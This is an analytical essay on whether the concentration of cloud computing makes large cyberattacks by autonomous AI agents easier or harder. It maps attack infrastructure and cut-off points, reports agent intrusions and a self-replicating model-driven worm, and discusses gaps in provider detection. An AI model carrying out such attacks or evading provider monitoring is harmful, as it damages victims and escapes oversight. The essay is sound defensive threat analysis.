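# Cloud concentration and the feasibility of large cyberattacks run by AI agents

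## What a large AI-run attack needs from computing providers

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and networking over the internet. A customer opens an account, requests a machine through a web page or a program, and usually has it within minutes. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which the US standards institute NIST recommends to federal agencies, describes a service that customers can use without dealing with anyone at the provider. The provider pools its hardware among many customers and reassigns it as demand shifts. Capacity can grow so fast that it often appears unlimited to the customer. The provider also meters each customer's use, and can monitor and control it.

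A company that sells this service is a cloud provider. The largest, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Three of them held about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure and platforms in 2023, according to *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2024). Smaller hosts also rent out servers. Content delivery networks, a related business, keep copies of a website on servers near its readers and pass other requests to the website's own server. Visitors connect to the network's address and may never see the address of the server behind it.

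Customers of one cloud provider share its buildings, its hardware and its control plane, meaning the provider's own systems for identity, configuration and management. These systems are meant to keep customers separate, and mostly they do. But Pendleton and colleagues note that criminal groups and foreign intelligence services have exploited cloud identity and encryption-key management to get into several customers' systems.

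An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as breaking into someone's systems. The model writes out an action, ordinary software performs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. Attackers' use of agents changed quickly during 2026. In early September, Google's threat analysts had not yet observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). By mid-November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous frameworks of several agents. In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking its AWS credentials, and related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, according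 to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

Anyone who wants to run many AI agents needs computing power, and a few companies own most of what is for rent. Whether this concentration makes a large attack easier or harder depends largely on the part of the attack in question.

### The parts of an attack

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and a capable model needs specialised chips for it. The agent's tools run on separate staging machines, which can be on a different continent from the model. These are rented or hijacked computers that the attacker uses to launch or relay the attack. The attacker sends instructions to machines already compromised through a channel called command and control. All of this traffic reaches the victim from a set of network addresses, which are usually the only part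 of the attacker's equipment that the victim can see.

Each part has several possible suppliers, and most of them can end an attacker's access to a model, machine, account or network (a cut-off). In the table, a model provider is a company that sells access to a model it runs on machines it owns or rents.

| Part | Who could supply it | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | A model provider; rented cloud chips; a hijacked customer account; the attacker's own hardware | The model provider; the cloud provider that owns the chips; the owner of the hijacked account |
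| Staging machines | A cloud provider or smaller host; a hijacked customer account; a compromised home device; the attacker's own hardware | The host; the account's or device's owner; the networks that carry the host's traffic |
| Command and control | Accounts on public internet services; rented servers; the attacker's own hardware | The service or host; network operators that block the channel |
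| Network addresses | Cloud machines; a previous victim's network; home devices | The cloud provider; the device's owner or internet provider; the target, by refusing traffic from the address |
| Victims' systems | Already in place, in a cloud or on the victim's premises | The victim; its cloud provider, by suspending credentials or isolating machines |

Bulletproof hosts promise customers that they will ignore complaints about abuse. Their business overlaps with the concentrated cloud market. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes them as increasingly reselling capacity leased or stolen from legitimate data centres and cloud providers, some of which are unaware of it. The hosts spread their customers thinly over many networks, so a defender who blocks a whole network also blocks a lot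 of innocent traffic. They can also obtain a new network number within two to five business days and move their addresses to it.

Attackers use home devices for a different purpose, which is to make their traffic look ordinary. A residential proxy is a home device that relays someone else's traffic, so that it appears to come from a household. Google (2026) estimated that one such network, NetNut, had at least 2 million devices, many of them smart TVs and streaming boxes. In a single week of June 2026, its analysts saw 316 separate clusters of hostile activity using suspected NetNut devices. Yet the network's operators still depended on a hyperscaler for part of their command and control, which they ran through Google accounts that Google then disabled.

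A hijacked customer account is probably the most useful source of computing, because it can provide inference, staging machines and addresses together, at someone else's expense. Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at three kinds of company AI system in which the intruders wanted credentials and computing power they could turn into money. Average underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, according to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike described a May 2026 case in which an intruder used one stolen cloud identity to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in an initial two-minute burst (Business Standard, 2026). Security people call this practice LLMjacking, and Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills.

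Hijacking also weakens the most obvious safeguard, the know-your-customer check, in which a provider verifies who is renting its machines, as banks do with their customers. Egan and Heim proposed one for sellers of very large amounts of AI computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). CISA recommends a simpler version for internet providers, who would ask applicants for proof of identity, a one-cent payment to confirm bank details, and a code that the applicant has to send, since bulletproof hosts often sign up with addresses and phone numbers that can only receive messages. Checks like these make it harder to open an account, but they don't stop an attacker from hijacking one whose honest owner has already passed them.

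### Where concentration matters

Concentration, the degree to which a few companies supply a service, can matter in three places: where the attacking model runs, where the attacker stages the attack, and where the victims are. The level of concentration can differ among them. An attacker might run a model on privately owned chips, stage the attack from a dozen small hosting companies, and target companies that all keep their data with one hyperscaler. The hyperscaler could then protect the victims but would have no control over the model.

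The three places can also be the same. In a campaign that Google's investigators traced in 2026, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, set up a framework of agents there and harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacks on other victims came from the first victim's own addresses, so the traffic looked legitimate, SiliconANGLE reported.

### Three ways to run the model

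The simplest arrangement is an agent that calls a model provider's service over the internet. Every instruction and reply passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can look for signs of an attack, refuse requests and close the account. Google disables the projects and accounts of people who misuse its Gemini models in this way. If the model provider rents its chips from a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler could in principle step in too, but only by cutting off all the model provider's other customers, so it is unlikely to do so.

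The difficulty is knowing which account to close. A victim sees addresses and staging machines, but may be unable to tell from them whose model is behind the attack. After agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the model was hosted or open-weight. The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not make the connection until around 18 July, five days after the activity ended, according to Fortune (2026).

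An open-weight model's trained parameters can be downloaded by anyone and run on any suitable hardware, and the developer can't shut down a downloaded copy. If an attacker runs such a model on rented chips, only the cloud provider is in a position to monitor that use, and it sees much less than a model provider does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud providers have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. From these, a provider could probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the work takes. It couldn't determine more detailed properties, such as what data went into training, without access to the customer's code and data. By the same reasoning, a provider could notice that a customer is running a model without knowing that the model is attacking someone.

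Providers can still disconnect attacking agents, and Heim and colleagues list disabling a system that behaves like a computer worm among the things a provider could do. But their scheme is meant for customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A group of attacking agents might need only a tiny fraction of that, which would place it among the many ordinary customers. A know-your-customer check at sign-up, or a complaint about staging machines rented on the same account, seems more likely to expose the attacker than the pattern of chip use. These are judgments about what providers could do, since documented attacks of exactly this kind are hard to find and there is little record of what providers have done.

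That leaves chips the attacker has stolen or owns. Google's analysts suspect that UNC6508, a group they link to China, has already run open-weight models inside cloud environments it had broken into. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, points out that this gives attackers free computing power and less outside monitoring. But the chips are still in a cloud provider's building, and the provider or the account's owner can turn the machines off once either notices the intrusion. The intruder may also have to ask the provider for more chips, which gives the provider a chance to review the account and refuse. In one intrusion that Mitchell recounts, the attacker got into a victim's cloud with a leaked access token, switched on AI services, started up machines, and then requested a higher quota of graphics chips.

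Attackers who run the model on their own hardware can be cut off from it only by a police raid or by an internet provider disconnecting them. However, they have to buy the chips in advance and cannot quickly add more. Their agents also still have to reach victims. Unless the attackers are willing to use addresses that can be traced to them, they need staging machines and addresses from other suppliers, who can still cut them off. Running the model on their own hardware therefore removes only one of the five rows in the table.

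### What "large-scale" and "feasible" mean

A large attack may have many victims, run many agents at once, or last a long time, and each strains the attacker's supplies differently. Attacking many victims takes many addresses, or addresses that the victims can't practically block. Running many agents at once takes a lot of inference and many staging machines. A long attack may need little of anything on a given day, but it gives every supplier more time to notice. The six-hour credential harvest had many victims but was very short. UNC6508's campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions has gone on for years, which makes it a different problem for providers, even if it uses few machines on any one day.

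An attack is feasible if the attacker can afford the resources it needs, obtain them, and keep them until the attack reaches its goal. An attacker can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A stolen account costs the thief little, but the thief may lose access within hours. A well-funded group may be able to pay for a thousand chips but lack an account that a provider will approve for that many.

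How long an attacker needs computing depends on the goal. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to", according to SiliconANGLE. If an attack is over in six hours, a cut-off on the second day comes too late to help the victims. The success of a longer attack depends on whether the attacker can replace what a provider takes away. After disrupting the proxy network IPIDEA in January 2026, Google saw that proxy operators who lose devices start buying capacity from their competitors.

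### Two opposed hypotheses

One view is that concentration helps attackers. Companies that share a provider share its control plane and much of its software, so a single weakness may expose many of them, and agents can try to exploit it against all of them at the same time. Insurers told Pendleton and colleagues that moving to the cloud has probably reduced the number and size of small losses, but that the largest possible loss could now be much larger. The cloud also gives attackers the same instant, self-service capacity it gives everyone else, and an agent can order machines as easily as a person can. Attackers can also hide behind a big provider's network, because few defenders can block it without disrupting their own operations.

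The opposing view is that concentration hinders attackers, since it leaves them dependent on a few companies that meter everything they sell. A provider with millions of customers can recognise behaviour in one account that it has already seen in another, and can end an attacker's access across its whole network with a single decision. Any agreement would also need fewer parties. Heim and colleagues observe that there are far fewer providers able to support the most advanced AI than banks that already check their customers. The agencies behind CISA's guide seem to partly share this view, since one of their stated aims is to make bulletproof hosting so unattractive that criminals have to use legitimate providers, who respond to complaints and to the police.

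The second view is most open to doubt on whether providers would notice an attack, since they can't disconnect an attacker nobody has spotted. Pendleton and colleagues point out that when customers rent machines and run them themselves, a provider may know little beyond billing data and traffic patterns. Proponents of the first view, meanwhile, have to explain why an attacker would use a hyperscaler's machines at all if smaller hosts ask fewer questions. Both views could also be right, since concentration among victims might increase the damage a successful attack can do while concentration among suppliers makes success less likely. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how quickly providers notice an attack and how much computing the attacker can then find elsewhere.

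## How concentrated cloud computing is, by different measures

The usual measure of cloud concentration is each provider's share of customer spending. The research firm Synergy estimates that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (reported in Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). AWS received 26% of that, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a combined 61% among the three hyperscalers. Alibaba and Oracle came next, with about 4% each.

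### What the spending figures count

Synergy's total covers rented machines, platforms on which customers build their own software, and hosted private clouds, in which a provider sets machines aside for one customer. It excludes computing that a company runs for its own use, such as the machines behind Google's search engine, because nobody pays rent for it. Synergy tracks more than 120 providers, according to *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, a page by its parent company, TechInsights.

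A higher figure, 67%, has circulated for the second quarter of 2026. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) gave the three companies 28%, 20% and 15% of the whole market, or 63%. The 67% was their share of public cloud alone, which excludes hosted private clouds. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) applied it to the whole market, although the shares in the same article add up to 63%. The public-cloud figure may be the better one for questions about attackers, because a stranger can rent a public machine in minutes, whereas a hosted private cloud usually starts with a negotiated contract.

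The combined share has changed very little. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in the third quarter of 2025, so the newest figure returns it to its level three years earlier. AWS's share has fallen throughout, from a little over 32% in 2021 to 26% now. At first, Microsoft and Google gained most of the share AWS lost. More recently, fast-growing companies that mainly rent out AI computing have weakened the older providers' position, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026).

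Other research firms report higher shares. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion, up 25% in Q3 2025* gave the three hyperscalers 66% of the market, compared with Synergy's 63% for the same quarter. Omdia put AWS at 32%, Microsoft at 22% and Google at 11%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cloud market grows 25 per cent as enterprises move beyond AI pilots* (2025). Part of the gap seems to come from what each firm counts as AWS's cloud revenue. AWS reported about $33 billion for that quarter, which is 32% of Omdia's market total and matches the share Omdia gave it. The same revenue is 31% of Synergy's slightly larger total, but Synergy gave AWS only 29%, so it probably leaves out some of what AWS sells.

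Compare the Cloud's *Cloud data infrastructure rising from desk* (2026) reports that Omdia's figures for the following quarter were nearly the same, at 32%, 22% and 12%. Gartner, a third firm, put AWS at around 37% in 2025, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). That is eight points above Synergy's figure for the third quarter of that year, and readers could easily mistake the difference for a trend if they aren't told which firm produced each figure.

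### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Three companies with a combined share of 61% could be equal in size, or one could be much larger than the other two. Economists distinguish these cases with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each company's percentage share and add up the squares, so one large company counts for much more than several small ones with the same total share. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four companies with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20, for an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many small companies has an HHI close to zero.

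With Synergy's shares for the third quarter of 2025, the three hyperscalers contribute 29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410 points to the HHI. With the newest shares, they contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293. Smaller companies add little. Haranas lists Alibaba and Oracle at 4% each, SpaceX at 3%, Anthropic, the AI cloud CoreWeave and Salesforce at 2% each, and twelve companies at around 1%. Together they add 65 points, which brings the HHI to 1,358. Even smaller companies hold the last tenth of the market and could add about 10 points at most. Dividing 10,000 by 1,358 gives 7.4, so the cloud market is about as concentrated as one with seven companies of equal size.

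| Quarter | Whose estimate | AWS | Microsoft | Google | Three together | Sum of the three squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Synergy Research Group | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% | 1,410 |
| Q3 2025 | Omdia, in Cyprus Mail | 32% | 22% | 11% | 66% | 1,629 |
| Q4 2025 | Omdia, in Compare the Cloud | 32% | 22% | 12% | 66% | 1,652 |
| Q1 2026 | Synergy, in CRN | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% | 1,421 |
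| Q2 2026 | Synergy Research Group | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% | 1,409 |
| Q3 2026 | Synergy, in Haranas | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 1,293 |

Some rows seem to be a point out because of rounding. Rounding also makes small changes less meaningful. If each of the newest shares were half a percentage point higher or lower, the sum would move by about 60 points. The fall over the past year was larger, at 117 points, but Synergy and Omdia differ by 219 points for a single quarter, nearly twice that fall.

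US merger guidelines treat a market that scores between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud computing is moderately concentrated by either firm's count. The US Department of Justice's 2010 guidelines set these thresholds higher, at 1,500 and 2,500. Under those guidelines, the cloud market would have counted as moderately concentrated using Omdia's shares but not using Synergy's. Regulators set the thresholds to judge whether a merger would give companies too much market power. They don't measure how many companies one intrusion could reach or how many providers would have to cooperate to stop an attacker.

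A worldwide index also averages over different regional markets. The United States accounts for 44% of the spending, according to ServerNews, and its companies dominate the total. Omdia's *Mainland China's Cloud Infrastructure Market Returns to Over 20% Growth* gives Alibaba 34% of the mainland Chinese market in the second quarter of 2025, Huawei 17% and Tencent 10%. The squares of these shares add up to 1,545, so China's market is at least as concentrated as the world's, but around different companies. In Haranas's list, seven Chinese providers together have about 10% of world spending. An attacker cut off by all three American hyperscalers could in principle rent from any of these seven, and a fault in AWS's control plane would not affect most of their customers.

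### Who hosts popular websites

Spending figures give most weight to the customers with the largest bills. Web researchers count sites instead, which is a closer measure of how many organisations depend on a provider.

Akiwate, Habib and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison between countries, in *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web*. They took the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries, using browsing data from Chrome users who agree to share it. Many sites are popular in several countries, so the sample had about 588,000 domains. In May 2023 they looked up each domain's network address and recorded which organisation runs the network it belongs to.

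To turn these counts into one number per country, they imagined a web in which every site has a host of its own, and calculated how much work it would take to get there from the real one. Suppose a host has *a* sites out of a total of *C*. To end up alone, each of its sites has to move a distance of (*a* − 1)/*C*, and each site makes up 1/*C* of the whole. The host therefore contributes *a*(*a* − 1)/*C*² to the work. Adding up all the hosts gives the centralization score:

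*S* = Σ (*a*/*C*)² − 1/*C*

The first term is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10,000. With 10,000 sites per country, the second term is only 0.0001, so multiplying a score by 10,000 gives approximately the usual HHI.

Thailand had the highest score, 0.3548. Cloudflare, a content delivery network, served 60% of its popular sites, which accounts for nearly the whole score. Iran had the lowest score, 0.0411. No host served more than 14% of its popular sites, and it took 80 hosts to cover 90% of them. Southeast Asia was the most concentrated region and Central Asia the least. European countries were mostly below average because many of their sites use regional hosts.

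The United States was the median country, with a score of 0.1358. The HHI for worldwide cloud spending in late 2026 happens to be the same, but the two figures reflect different companies' shares. Cloudflare was the largest host in every country except Japan, where Amazon was, but it isn't among the 21 companies that Haranas lists with 1% or more of cloud spending. Akiwate and colleagues also found that a country's score closely followed its reliance on Cloudflare and Amazon (a correlation of 0.90), and had little to do with its reliance on other large global hosts, such as Akamai and the other two hyperscalers, Google and Microsoft (0.19).

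The method's main weakness is that it records only the company that answers the visitor. If a shop keeps its website and customer database with AWS and puts Cloudflare in front, the study counts the shop as Cloudflare's. It therefore can't show how many sites keep their data with a hyperscaler, which matters most if an attacker gets into the hyperscaler's control plane. The study is better evidence about who can filter traffic. In Thailand, one company stood between visitors and 60% of the popular sites, so it could block hostile traffic to all of them.

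Sites also share suppliers other than hosts. The domain name system, which translates a site's name into its network address, is about as concentrated as hosting, mostly because sites tend to buy both from one company. In Indonesia, Cloudflare provided domain name service to 65% of popular sites. Certificate authorities, which verify a site's identity for browsers, are far more concentrated than hosts because browsers trust only a handful, nearly all in the United States.

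American companies hosted the largest share of popular sites in all but five of the 150 countries. In African countries, domestic companies hosted only 3% of popular sites on average. An African government that wanted an attacking machine disconnected, or a victim's site protected, would usually have to ask a foreign company. But popular sites are an imperfect guide to hospitals, utilities and government offices, because much of what an attacker would want from these isn't on a public website.

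Earlier studies found similar patterns in smaller or differently chosen samples. As Akiwate and colleagues recount, Kumar and colleagues studied the 500 most popular sites in each of 50 countries and found that centralization had increased over time. Hoang and colleagues counted domains and found that large providers put large numbers of them on shared hosts. Zembruzki and colleagues examined 19 top-level domains (such as .com or .fr) and found that the choice of host followed geography and language.

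Habib, Ruth and colleagues published *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure*, the final version of the 150-country study, at a networking conference in September 2025. That November, *A Handful of Companies Control the Majority of the Internet's Core Infrastructure*, in the newsletter practicespace, summarised an analysis of the million most popular domains and described the result as "extreme consolidation". A sample that large includes many small organisations that would never appear in a national top 10,000, so it is probably a better guide to the range of possible victims.

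### Where AI computing is for sale

The market for renting AI chips is growing faster than the rest of cloud computing, and market share is shifting between providers more quickly. Synergy estimated in mid-2026 that cloud services specific to generative AI were growing by 165% a year, compared with 43% for the cloud market as a whole. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* predicted that the whole market would grow by 27% in 2026, but by the third quarter Synergy was measuring growth of 55%.

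Gartner (2026) forecast that customers would spend $23.3 billion during 2026 on rented AI machines for inference and $19 billion on machines for training. Inference would make up 55% of the total in 2026 and 59% in 2027. A provider trying to detect an attack would learn very little from seeing a customer run a model if most AI customers were doing the same. If an attack needed $1 million of inference, it would account for about 0.004% of the inference spending forecast for 2026.

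Many companies other than the hyperscalers now sell cloud computing. Analysts use the term "neoclouds" for newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, and others include Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda. Synergy counted nine neoclouds among the 40 largest cloud providers in the second quarter of 2026. Each is small next to AWS, but an attacker looking for chips has more places to try than a few years ago. A new neocloud may also have less experience with abuse than a company that has handled complaints for twenty years. For this risk, how strictly each provider checks its customers matters more than its market share.

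Companies that develop AI models have also started to appear in the rankings as cloud providers. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in 2026, entered Synergy's list at 3% and Anthropic entered at 2%, while OpenAI is at about 1%. An index of market shares counts each of them as a separate supplier, but they aren't fully separate. Omdia attributed part of AWS's growth in late 2025 to demand from its partnership with Anthropic, and part of Azure's to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the Cyprus Mail reported. Google, the third-largest cloud provider, develops its own Gemini models. Each of the three hyperscalers therefore has close ties to a leading model developer or is one itself.

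By a rough calculation, counting Anthropic's 2% as part of AWS and OpenAI's 1% as part of Microsoft would raise the HHI from 1,358 to 1,500. This overstates the overlap to the extent that the two developers rent from other companies or run their own machines. Still, it suggests that the market has fewer independent suppliers than the table lists. Because of these ties, a failure or intrusion at one hyperscaler could also affect a model provider that the table lists separately.

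Rental figures are also a poor measure of how many AI chips each company has, because they leave out chips that developers own and use to run their own models. Companies that build mainly for their own use, as Google and SpaceX partly do, probably hold a larger share of AI chips than of the rental market. An attacker can't directly rent chips that a developer keeps for its own use, but can reach them by opening or stealing an account with the model provider.

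### Why a share of spending is not a share of victims, abuse or spare capacity

AWS's 26% share measures spending, not the proportion of potential victims that depend on AWS. One AI developer can spend as much as many thousands of small firms. If that developer doubles its order with AWS, AWS's share rises even though no more organisations depend on it. Spending on the cloud rose by 55% in a year, and the number of organisations that use a cloud surely grew by less, so much of the market's recent growth has come from existing customers spending more.

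Indirect customers cause an error in the opposite direction. If a company sells payroll software to 5,000 businesses and runs it all on Azure, Synergy would record one customer's bill, but an intruder in that account might reach the records of all 5,000. Many organisations also use two or three providers, so counting the victims exposed at each one would give percentages that add up to more than 100.

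Abuse follows spending even less closely, because attackers look for providers that ask few questions, accounts they can steal, and addresses that look harmless. The home devices in a proxy network like NetNut don't appear in any cloud ranking. Money that an attacker pays to a bulletproof host can also end up in a hyperscaler's revenue if the host is reselling the hyperscaler's machines.

Counting hostile traffic by the network it comes from would be more direct, but it would share the weakness of the web-hosting study, because it would record only the last machine the traffic passed through. If an agent ran on rented chips in one cloud and sent its traffic through household televisions, that traffic would count against the households' internet providers. A very large provider could also top the list because it has millions of machines, even if a much smaller proportion were hostile than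 at a host in tenth place. Anyone comparing providers would need the rate of abuse per machine or per address, and the time each provider takes to act on a complaint.

Paying customers already use most of the machines behind a provider's market share. How much a new customer can rent depends on how many machines are idle and on the provider's quota for new accounts. AWS was short of computing capacity for part of 2025, according to Omdia. At such times, the largest provider may have less to offer an attacker than a small one with idle machines. An attacker who uses a stolen account is limited to the quota its owner had already obtained.

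Providers other than the three hyperscalers held 39% of the market in the third quarter of 2026. That share came to about $65 billion, close to the $68 billion that Synergy gave for the entire cloud market three years earlier. Some of the increase reflects expensive AI chips rather than more machines, and much of the capacity is committed under contracts. Even so, the supply of computing outside the hyperscalers has grown while their combined share has stayed almost the same.

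## Theoretical arguments about concentration, attack and cut-off

Whether concentration helps attackers depends on how a provider's size changes what an attacker can reach and how long the attacker can keep using a machine, which market shares alone don't show. Most of the relevant theory is older than AI agents and deals with Windows worms, payments between banks and infected home computers, so some of its premises fit clouds badly.

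### Shared weakness

Windows made up 94% of the operating-system software sold to American consumers in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called this a monoculture, like a farm with a single crop that one blight can destroy. They thought a country could protect its few unique systems, such as those for emergency calls, by concentrating money and experts on them. They worried about the many ordinary computers. A worm that takes over one Windows machine can use it to attack the next, and it doesn't have to adapt because nearly all of them have the same flaws, so owning more computers of the same kind gives no protection. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in a critical industry.

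A similar cap on each provider's share of worldwide cloud spending would change nothing, since even AWS has only 26%. But most organisations in one industry or country may still use the same provider. Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* lists Amazon's cloud services among the monocultures that companies adopt to save money. A provider endangers many customers at once only if they share a weakness, an attacker can use it against all of them, and the attack finishes before the provider repairs it.

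Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of a breach this year. If the risks are independent, an average of 10 organisations will have a breach, and the number will usually fall between 4 and 16. The chance that all 1,000 will have one is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Now suppose instead that they all depend on one provider, which has a 1% chance of a break-in that exposes every customer. The average is still 10, but there is now a 1% chance that all 1,000 will have a breach and a 99% chance that none will.

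A large provider can afford better security than most of its customers could, so a fairer comparison might give it a risk of 0.1%. The average then falls from 10 to 1, and the total loss becomes ten times rarer but no smaller.

| Arrangement | Average number breached | Chance of no breaches | Chance that all 1,000 are breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
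| One shared risk of 1% | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| One shared risk of 0.1% | 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Shared risk of 0.1%, plus 0.9% for each organisation separately | about 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because cloud customers keep some risks of their own, such as a stolen password. In that row, customers are no safer on average than they would be with independent risks, and they take on a one-in-a-thousand chance of all losing everything at once.

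Each organisation, looking only at its own risk, has good reason to choose the provider with the 0.1% risk. A government may see it differently if the 1,000 organisations are hospitals. When ten hospitals lose their systems, ambulances can go to others, but they can't if all 1,000 fail on the same day.

The example also assumes that the provider's risk stays the same however many customers it has. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), calculated the risk to a company when any one person's infection can spread to the whole company. If each of *n* people has a risk *x* of infection, the company's risk is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ. With 5,000 employees, it passes 50% once each person's risk exceeds about 1 in 7,200. Similarly, if each of a provider's 1,000 customers gave intruders a 0.01% chance of reaching the control plane, the provider's risk from this source alone would be about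 9.5%. The provider's risk therefore depends heavily on how well it separates its customers from one another and from its own systems.

Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, made one of the best-known objections in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He pointed out that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. If a shared flaw reaches only 1% of the organisations in the example, the worst case is 10 breaches instead of 1,000.

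Diversity also costs money. In *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to his co-author Geer by comparing companies to airlines, which standardise on a few types of aircraft even though a design fault could ground the whole fleet. Schneier added that two operating systems are little better than one, and that a company running both is exposed to attacks on either. He thought experts locking down one system would usually do better than less expert staff looking after two.

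Another solution is to keep the monoculture but make its copies differ. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence. For example, software can arrange a program differently in each computer's memory, so an attack that works on one copy may fail on another. Microsoft announced a feature of this kind for Windows in March 2006, and Geer felt vindicated, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

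These objections are weaker against a shared control plane than against a shared operating system. Each Windows computer runs its own copy of the system in its own environment, but a cloud provider's customers all use the same running system. A customer's own firewall may not help if an intruder can issue commands as the provider. But the provider can repair the flaw for everyone at once, whereas the Slammer worm spread through computers that had not installed a patch released six months earlier. A control plane is also the kind of unique system that Geer and colleagues thought experts could guard.

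AI agents weaken the case for diversity as well. Worms like Slammer depended on identical targets because they could only repeat one attack. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a worm driven by a model that could find weaknesses in systems it had not encountered before. An attacker with many such agents could work on a thousand different systems at once, so the victims' risks would be correlated even if they shared no software or provider. Shared weaknesses would still save the attacker time and computing power, but they would be less necessary than they were for Slammer in 2003.

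### The chokepoint

Banks in more than 200 countries arrange payments by sending messages through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. About 11,000 institutions used it by 2016, and they can hardly leave because each needs to reach the others. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) uses SWIFT to explain how networks that businesses built for efficiency can give governments power. New members tend to connect where most others already are, so over time most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut its adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect").

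To watch or exclude others through a hub, a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as authority over the hub. It may have the laws and agencies for watching but not for excluding. Farrell and Newman concluded that the United States, together with its allies, could do both with SWIFT. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information, but it had no institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other countries.

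Their theory is about states. A cloud provider that wants to remove one abusive customer has an easier task, because it can usually close the account under its own terms of service. But the cut-off works only if the provider knows about the attack, wants to stop it and is able to.

To recognise an attack, the provider has to identify the right account in time and be confident that the activity isn't, say, a security company testing a client's defences. No single company sees all malicious activity. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues, 2012) cites a survey in which Dutch internet providers said they warned every customer they knew to be infected. They warned or quarantined only about 10% of infected customers, because each provider's list of infections was incomplete.

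Whether the provider wants to act depends partly on who is paying. An intruder in a hijacked account runs up a bill that the owner will dispute, which gives the provider a financial reason to intervene, but an attacker who pays on time brings in revenue. Closing an innocent customer's account could also do serious damage, particularly if the customer is a hospital or a bank. Hofmeyr and colleagues found that internet providers have weak incentives to act, because the provider pays to clean up an infected computer while the harm falls mostly on other people.

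A provider's ability to cut off an attacker is partly technical and partly legal. The provider has to find all the attacker's machines, including any under other names, and keep the attacker from opening another account. If the attacker goes through a reseller, the provider may not know which customer is using which machine.

Suppose a provider has an 80% chance of knowing in time, an 80% chance of being willing to act if it knows, and an 80% chance of succeeding if it tries. The cut-off then works 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. Perfect detection would raise this only to 64%.

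When an attacker uses several suppliers, the chance of stopping the attack depends on whether the attacker needs all of them or just one. Suppose an attack needs inference from one company, staging machines from another and home IP addresses from a third, and each company has an independent 51% chance of cutting the attacker off. Any one of them can stop the attack, so the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.49³, or 88%. If the attacker instead has staging machines at three hosts and needs only one of the hosts, all three must cut the attacker off. With the same 51% chance at each host, the chance of that is 0.51³, or 13%.

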